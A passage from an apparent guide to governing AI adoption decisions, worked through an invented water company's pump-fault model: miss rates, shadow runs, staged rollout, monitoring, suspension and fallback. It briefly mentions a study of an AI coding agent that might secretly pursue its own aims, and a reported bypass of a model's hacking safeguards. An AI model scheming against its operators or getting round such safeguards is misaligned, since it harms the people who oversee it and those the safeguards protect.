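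They advise explaining technical terms and defining phrases like "unacceptable risk". They also advise describing risks by how often things go wrong, because people take more risks when they hear only how often things go right. The pump summary should therefore state that the model misses one fault in 50, not that it catches 98%. It should also state that inspections miss one in ten, or the board will compare the model's failure rate with the crews' success rate.

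### Recording what the decision-maker understands

In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system. Software can now write a fluent, well-organised case that nobody has thought through. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that reviewers who read a fluent case may wrongly believe they understand it, and discover how little they know only when someone asks them to explain it.

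Bloomfield proposes two records. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is enough for the decision, including which simplifications it relies on and why they are close enough to the truth. For the pumps, one simplification is that faults arrive at a steady 200 a year. Each person involved also writes a Personal Understanding Statement, recording what they understand about the system, the evidence and the remaining doubts. This statement extends the sentencing statement from the assessor to the system's developers and the people who decide whether to use it.

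A busy director could ask an AI system to write the personal statement, which would defeat the statement's purpose. Bloomfield suggests tests that would make this harder. Reviewers might have to find a flaw in a plausible machine-written argument, retell a formal argument as a coherent story, or defend their conclusions without the software. Bloomfield also wants the process to include deliberate pauses, so that people have to question an automated output before accepting it.

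*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial of the method on a decision facing an invented robotics company. The company wanted an AI agent to write code for its products, and the danger was that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The paper also applies the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI.

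The researchers applied the method to both. They found that writing down what they understood also led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They designed tests of whether a decision-maker can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, but nobody has taken them yet. The trial therefore shows that people can produce the records, but not that decision-makers who use them understand more or choose better. Bloomfield, who proposed the method, was one of the researchers.

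The five abilities are still a good basis for questioning a board, and it would take only about 20 minutes. For the pumps, the chair could ask each director:

| Ability | Question |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why might a model that missed 2% of faults in the supplier's test miss more of ours? |
| Reason | Why is a cut-out that fails on 5% of misses acceptable if the model misses 2% of faults, but not if it misses 3.2%? |
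| Predict | What happens to serious outages if the cut-out fails on 10% of the model's misses? |
| Challenge | Which claim in the case would you attack first? |
| Revise | What result would change your mind? |

A director who can't answer may still be able to make the decision. Under the trial's method, people also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. A director who doesn't know how the model processes a recording could reasonably rely on an engineer for that. It would be much more serious if the director didn't know what happens when the cut-out fails.

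### A one-page summary for the board

The engineering manager could draft the summary from the assurance case, with the independent assessor checking every figure against it. For the invented company, it might look like this:

| Item | Summary |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the model may replace routine inspections at all 40 stations |
| Assessor's conclusion | Not yet. The evidence supports running the model alongside inspections |
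| Limits of use | Advice only, from one dated version. Cut-outs stay in place. People inspect any make of pump missing from the training data |
| Miss rate | 12 of 600 faults in other companies' pumps, or 2%. With 95% confidence, no more than 3.2% for similar faults. This means about four to six missed faults a year |
| Consistency | Repeated runs gave the same answers. A retrained model with the same miss rate missed mostly different faults |
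| Comparison with inspections | Inspections miss 10%, or 20 faults a year. The model would save £280,000 to £400,000 a year. Serious outages are now 0.2 a year. With a 2% miss rate, they could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.4, against a limit of 0.25 |
| Untested conditions | Floods, changes of sensor, and false alarms on healthy pumps |
| Remaining doubts | How often the cut-out fails on faults the model misses, and how well the model works on the old make of pump |
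| What would change the conclusion | In favour of ending inspections: at most one miss in 78 faults at our own stations, and good evidence that the cut-out fails on no more than 3.9% of misses. Against using the model: a miss rate of 6% or more |
| Who is accountable | The board, for accepting the risk. The engineering manager, by name, for keeping the model within its limits |

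## Making the decision and keeping it under review

The water company's board has its one-page summary and must now decide how much the pump model may do, what evidence would justify letting it do more, and who can switch it off.

### Five choices and two tests

| Choice | What it means for the pumps | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Keep inspecting and spend the money elsewhere | The model would break the limit on serious outages, or a cheaper method works as well |
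| Gather more evidence | Test the model on recordings of the company's own past faults | A quick test could change the decision |
| Run in shadow | The model checks live data, but crews don't see its alarms | Old recordings may not represent present conditions |
| Adopt with limited authority | Crews answer the alarms and carry on inspecting | The model looks useful, but the company can't yet rely on it |
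| Adopt fully | Routine inspections end | The model is good enough without them |

The board should first ask whether serious outages would stay within its limit of 0.25 a year. It should weigh the expected benefit against the expected cost only if the answer is yes. If it asked about money first, a large saving might tempt it to stretch the limit.

The company now has about 0.2 serious outages a year. Full adoption doesn't pass yet, because the estimated rate under it ranges from 0.04 to 0.4 a year. Using the model alongside inspections does pass, because the extra warnings shouldn't add to the current outages unless the crews start inspecting less carefully.

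The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies, scores the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. The likelihood score is too coarse to show whether a system meets the outage limit. An average of 0.25 outages a year means a 22% chance of at least one in any year, and 0.4 means a 33% chance. Both get a likelihood score of 3, which covers 20% to 50%, although the board would accept only the lower rate.

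The toolkit's list of responses is more useful. An organisation can avoid, limit, transfer or accept a risk. Transfer has limits when the risk is a sewage spill, because an insurer can pay for repairs but can't remove the sewage from the river.

### What the model is worth

The cost comparison depends mostly on the miss rate in service. These figures assume that the model replaces inspections, which miss faults that cost the company £1 million a year.

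| Miss rate in service | Cost of missed faults | Total with the AI system | Compared with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £200,000 | £600,000 | Gains £400,000 |
| 3.2% | £320,000 | £720,000 | Gains £280,000 |
| 6% | £600,000 | £1 million | Breaks even |
| 12% | £1.2 million | £1.6 million | Loses £600,000 |

The company's pumps may be harder to assess than those in the supplier's test. Suppose the company's engineers think there is a 25% chance that the model will miss 12% of faults in service, and a 75% chance that it will miss 2%. Adoption then gains £150,000 a year on average (75% of a £400,000 gain, minus 25% of a £600,000 loss).

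The 25% chance of a 12% miss rate is a judgment, and people may disagree about it. But adoption gains money on average unless that chance is above 40%, so the board doesn't need to settle whether it is 20% or 30%.

The company can use the same figures to work out the most it should pay to find out more. If it could learn the true miss rate before deciding, it would adopt the model at 2% and refuse it at 12%, for an average gain of £300,000 a year. Perfect information is therefore worth a further £150,000 for each year that the company would use the model, and no real test can be worth more than that on cost grounds.

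### What a shadow run adds

In a three-month shadow run, the model would check all 40 stations while the crews worked as usual, and about 50 faults would develop. Suppose the company decides beforehand to reject the model if it misses four or more of them.

| Result of the run | If the miss rate is really 2% | If it is really 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Three misses or fewer, so the company adopts the model | 98% | 13% |
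| Four misses or more, so the company rejects it | 2% | 87% |

If the model passes, the chance that it misses 12% of faults falls from 25% to about 4%. The company would gain an average of £274,000 a year by following this rule, £124,000 more than by adopting the model untested. A simple test provides over four-fifths of the value of perfect information.

The company would pay up to £100,000 for three months of a model it wasn't using. It would also give up £37,500, the average gain from adopting the model three months earlier. At £124,000 a year, it would recover both amounts in just over a year of use. The run would also include about 87,600 checks, nearly all on healthy pumps, which would fill the gap in the supplier's evidence on false alarms.

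A shadow run can't show that the company would stay within its outage limit. A model that misses 2% of faults would produce about one miss for every 50 faults, and one miss is almost no evidence of how often the temperature cut-out fails. A run in a dry summer wouldn't test the model in floods either.

Strict shadow running also means letting some pumps break. The crews would miss about five of the 50 faults, and a good model would have warned of most of those five. An engineer outside the crews could log every alarm and pass it on only if the next inspection doesn't find the fault. The company would still learn what the crews could find by themselves, and would save some of the pumps.

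### What the sums leave out

The comparison treats the £400,000 as extra spending and leaves out both the saving from ending inspections and the value of continuing them alongside the model. If the crews caught 90% of the faults the model missed, the same share they catch of all faults, they would save the company £180,000 a year if the model missed 2% of faults and £1.08 million if it missed 12%. With a 25% chance of the worse model, the expected saving is £405,000 a year. Ending inspections now would make financial sense only if they cost more than that. The crews may catch a smaller share of the faults the model misses, which would make inspections less valuable, but the company can measure this while both are running.

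The sums also depend on the company sticking with its first choice. If it could adopt the model, count the breakdowns and bring the inspectors back at once, a 12% model would cost it only £150,000 over three months. Immediate adoption would then be cheaper on average than a shadow run. The shadow run is worth paying for because inspectors who have left are hard to replace and the first sign of a bad model might be a serious outage.

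Real miss rates can differ from 2% and 12%, and installation, training and leaving the contract all cost money. The £50,000 per missed fault is also an average. Ten pump failures in the same storm may do far more than ten times the damage of one, because the company has limited crews and spare parts.

### The dispute over delay

While a board waits for more evidence, the present method goes on failing. The crews miss about five faults every three months, while a 2% model would miss one, so each quarter's delay allows four avoidable breakdowns and £200,000 of damage. These losses are easy to overlook because everyone is used to them. A board that demands strong evidence for a new method should remember that it may never have required any for the old one.

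The argument for waiting is that a company that waits can still adopt the model next year, while early adoption can be hard to undo because inspectors leave, the remaining staff lose practice, and other systems come to depend on the model's output.

This dispute has played out publicly in United States air traffic management. In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced SMART, an AI tool that predicts congestion and recommends changes to routes and departure times. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) quotes the head of the company that built it, who doesn't want traffic managers "to run on 1980s software". Don Beyer, a member of Congress whose district includes one of the first airports to use it, objected that the FAA was treating constituents as "guinea pigs". Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control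 tool* that Beyer later said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of these worries.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different steps. Not using the model leads to avoidable breakdowns, but dependence on it comes mainly from dismantling the alternative. The water company can use the model without ending inspections and, based on the figures above, it should. This compromise isn't always available. Swissgrid's staff, for example, hardly used their AI tool while it only advised them.

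If the board decides to wait, it should name the evidence it is waiting for and the date by which it expects to have it. Otherwise the company accepts the drawbacks of delay without learning anything from it.

### Expanding an AI system's role in stages

SMART began in a limited mode around three airports near Washington, DC. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, its purpose is to reduce delays, not to improve safety, and FAA staff and local managers are supposed to review every suggestion. Controllers still keep aircraft apart. These limits matter more than the small number of airports because they stop a bad suggestion from directly causing a collision.

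On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that more than two dozen lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before it expanded. The FAA didn't answer their questions in the announcement. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that officials said testing, training and assessments came before the expansion. But the controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in the design, testing or introduction of SMART (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

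According to the FAA's early results, SMART helped reroute 180 flights and saved an average of ten minutes on each. These results are evidence of a benefit, but they don't include how many suggestions staff rejected or how many turned out badly. Without those figures and the criteria for expansion, outsiders can't judge whether the first stage succeeded.

California publishes its criteria for driverless vehicles. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase takes at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the manufacturer must also prepare a safety case. The safety case has to provide the evidence that mileage can't,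 because even 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that it happens less than once in about 17,000 miles.

The California regulator can also limit a fleet's size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. A water company could similarly stop using the model for one make of pump, or whenever rivers are high, and keep using it otherwise.

In a British project, an AI system for air traffic control failed a test it had to pass. NATS, which provides most of the UK's air traffic control, is developing experimental AI agents that give instructions to aircraft. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the exam that trainee controllers take. Each agent handles three half-hour simulations that its developers haven't seen, and instructors grade it on safety, controlling, planning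 and coordination. It has to be satisfactory in all four, so efficient routing can't make up for poor safety.

One agent was unsatisfactory in all four areas in January 2025 and satisfactory in three by August, which still wasn't a pass, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* reports that developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up in real time, which made its planning worse. A test without time pressure would not have revealed this. Ninety minutes of simulation can expose poor technique, but it can't show that serious mistakes are rare.

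NATS also planned a shadow trial for 2026. Karp and Iannotta describe a design in which an agent receives live flight data but sends its instructions only to a simulated copy of the airspace. Real aircraft follow the human controllers, so the simulator must predict what would have happened if the aircraft had followed the agent instead. Any AI system that controls a process has this difficulty in a shadow run. The pump model avoids it because its warnings don't affect the pump if nobody sees them.

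For the pumps, the board could set out the stages like this:

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Reason to stop or step back |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month shadow run | At most three misses in about 50 faults, and no more than one false alarm in 1,000 checks | Four or more misses |
| Alarms go to crews, who keep inspecting for a year | At most six misses in 200 faults, and good evidence that cut-outs fail on no more than 3.9% of misses | Crews find fewer faults by themselves than they used to |
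| Inspections end at five stations where an overflow would do least harm | Crews answer alarms in time for a year, and inspectors can return within days | A serious outage, or four misses in 50 faults |
| Inspections end elsewhere, a few stations at a time | The board renews its approval every year | The same as for the five stations |

The test in the board's summary allowed at most one miss in 78 faults, but a model with a true miss rate of 2% would fail it nearly half the time. A longer test that allowed up to six misses in 200 faults would give the same 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 6%, and a 2% model would pass it 89% of the time.

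### Approval that depends on continued checks

Evidence gathered before adoption goes out of date, so the board also has to decide who will keep checking the model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-phase method for the US Department of Defense. Developers first write down what the system is for, what they must show about it, and how they will check it in service. They then test and improve it until stakeholders accept that it will do its job without unacceptable risk.

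The last phase continues as long as the system is in use. Staff monitor the system, control changes, deal with incidents and tell the people affected what they find. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever an unexpected risk appears. If they find a problem, the system may have to go back to an earlier phase.

The framework makes approval depend on this continuing work. The water company could do this by approving the model for 12 months at a time. If nobody presented the monitoring results to the board, the approval would lapse and the crews would resume full inspections. With an open-ended approval, the model would stay in use even if nobody reviewed the results.

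The framework leaves its users to set an acceptable failure rate, choose the tests and decide who does each job, and it offers no worked example. Developers set the criteria for their own systems, so an organisation that adds no firm limits could follow every step and still approve a poor model.

### Monitoring when failures appear late

A crew discovers a false alarm as soon as it opens the pump, but a missed fault may stay hidden for months. Suppose each missed fault takes three months to stop a pump. By the end of the first quarter without inspections, a model with a 12% miss rate would have missed about six faults, and nobody would know about any of them. The company therefore shouldn't treat a first quarter without stopped pumps as evidence that the model works.

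Random visits would find some of these faults sooner. If inspectors visited ten of the 40 stations each month, chosen at random, a station with a hidden fault would have a 58% chance of being visited at least once before its pump stopped. The choice has to be random, or inspectors might never find the faults that the model confidently ruled out.

Engineers can also watch for early signs of trouble, such as a change in the sensor readings or a rise in the number of pumps for which the software gives no assessment. For a maintenance model, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest statistical process control, which flags results outside their normal range. The pump model should raise about 45 alarms a month. A month with fewer than 25 or more than 66 would be very unusual and worth investigating.

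Monitoring the number of alarms would catch a broken sensor or a surge in false alarms, but not a rise in the miss rate. If the model went from missing 2% of faults to missing 12%, a sixfold increase, the number of alarms would fall by less than two a month, well within the normal variation. Only inspections, planted test cases and breakdown records would reveal the change.

The agencies also recommend keeping timestamped logs of the system's inputs and outputs, under an identity that can't be confused with a person's or another machine's. After an incident, investigators could then establish whether the model raised an alarm and whether anyone acted on it. The company should investigate near misses in the same way. Each fault that the model missed and the cut-out caught is a test of the cut-out that the company didn't have to arrange, and there will be far more of these than serious outages.

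### Updates and changes approved in advance

After every update, the company has to test the new version on the same 200 recordings it used to compare earlier versions. It could then run the new version in shadow beside the old one for a few weeks and send someone to look at the pumps on which they disagree. It also needs to add recordings of new faults to the set each year. If it keeps choosing whichever version does best on the same recordings, it will gradually favour models that suit those recordings more than its pumps.

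Full approval for every small change would be slow, and the company might put off useful improvements to avoid the work. Under US medical device regulation, a manufacturer can reduce this burden by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application for each.

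A plan for the pumps could let the supplier retrain the model on new recordings, provided that the new version misses no more faults overall and misses none that the cut-out wouldn't catch. The company would test for this itself. A different type of sensor, a new alarm threshold or permission to stop pumps would fall outside the plan and need a new decision from the board. Many small changes could add up to a large one, so the company should compare each version with both the previous version and the one the board originally approved.

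### Suspension and fallback

The company should agree in advance on what would justify suspending the model, because a manager who has championed the project will find it hard to stop it. Sensible triggers would be four misses in any 50 faults or an update made without notice.

A single serious outage in the first year after inspections end should also be enough for the company to resume them while it finds out whether the outage was just bad luck. An outage in that year is about eight times as likely if the company averages 0.4 serious outages a year as it is if the average is 0.04.

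The engineer on duty should be able to suspend the model without asking anyone, and only the board should be able to restore it after a serious failure. Some extra inspections from an unnecessary suspension are preferable to risking an overflow by suspending the model too late.

Suspending the model works only if crews can find faults without it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses, and to know what to do when an output is wrong. The company should also practise working without the model. It could switch the model off for a week each year, at a time the crews don't expect, and measure how long they take to reach all 40 stations and how many faults they find. If they do worse each year, the company is becoming more dependent on the model, even if the model hasn't changed.

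### Losing the supply

A company can lose access to an AI system that is working properly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

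As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Customers could have done nothing about this, however well they had tested the model for their own purposes.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. On 26 June the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but the exemption didn't cover Fable 5. An operator in another country might have had to wait for both models. The government then lifted the controls. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

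Free Press Journal reports that Fable 5 came back with a new filter, added by Anthropic, and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would handle the requests the filter blocked. An operator that had tested Fable 5 before June would therefore have needed to test it again, along with the older model.

If the water company lost its pump model for 19 days and had no inspectors, about ten faults would develop with no one looking for them. If they all led to breakdowns, they would cost about £520,000, more than the model gains in a good year. With a 5% chance of such a loss each year, the average cost is £26,000 a year, which hardly affects the cost comparison. The outage limit is the bigger worry, because if the cut-out failed on 10% of those faults, the company could expect one serious outage in the 19 days. If inspectors could return within three days, fewer than two faults would develop before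 they arrived.

The company could probably run the pump model on its own computers, because it is a small predictive model. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask whether a product can work on site without a constant connection to the supplier. A local copy would keep running if the supplier went bankrupt or its servers failed, although a government could still forbid its use. For a large language model that runs only on the developer's servers, the operator could test a second supplier's model in advance. This offers limited protection, because one government could restrict both suppliers. DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict its newest model to vetted partners at around the same time.

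Loss of supply is therefore a reason to keep a fallback that needs no AI, and to include its cost in the cost of adoption. If many operators relied on the same model, they would all lose it on the same day and compete for the same inspectors. Measuring dependence across a sector, as RAND Europe is trying to do, would therefore help regulators.

### When staff don't wait for a decision

A board can refuse an AI system and still end up with AI in its operations. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations about the use of unapproved AI tools. All the organisations reported such use except one, which had blocked the tools early. One interviewee estimated that 80% or 90% of people used them.

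Most staff used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations or write code. No interviewee knew of unapproved agents or of unapproved AI in safety-critical work. This is only partly reassuring, because the interviewees were leaders, who may not know what happens on a night shift. Some did know that staff had uploaded engineering drawings and other sensitive material.

Slow approval was one of the main causes of unapproved AI use. Some organisations plan their spending four or five years ahead, while anyone can open a chatbot in a minute. Delay therefore creates a risk that the board's calculations don't include. If the company takes two years to decide on an AI model for monitoring a pump, an engineer may start pasting motor readings into a chatbot and asking whether the pump needs a maintenance visit. The company would then be relying on a model with no known miss rate, no log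 and no limit on its use.

Blocking unapproved AI tools is only a partial solution. Several interviewees warned that it pushes people onto their own phones, where the organisation can't see what they do. Providing approved alternatives reduced unapproved use but didn't end it, especially when staff thought the approved tool was worse. Many organisations trained staff to protect data, but the training rarely covered unapproved tools directly.

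The water company could quickly approve a tool for low-risk writing and forbid staff to use any unassessed tool to decide whether a pump is safe to leave running. It should explain the ban, since most of the people involved are only trying to get their work done. Maintenance records could include a line for any AI tool that influenced a decision. Managers would have to treat honest entries as useful information, because if the first engineer to make one gets into trouble, nobody else will report using a tool.
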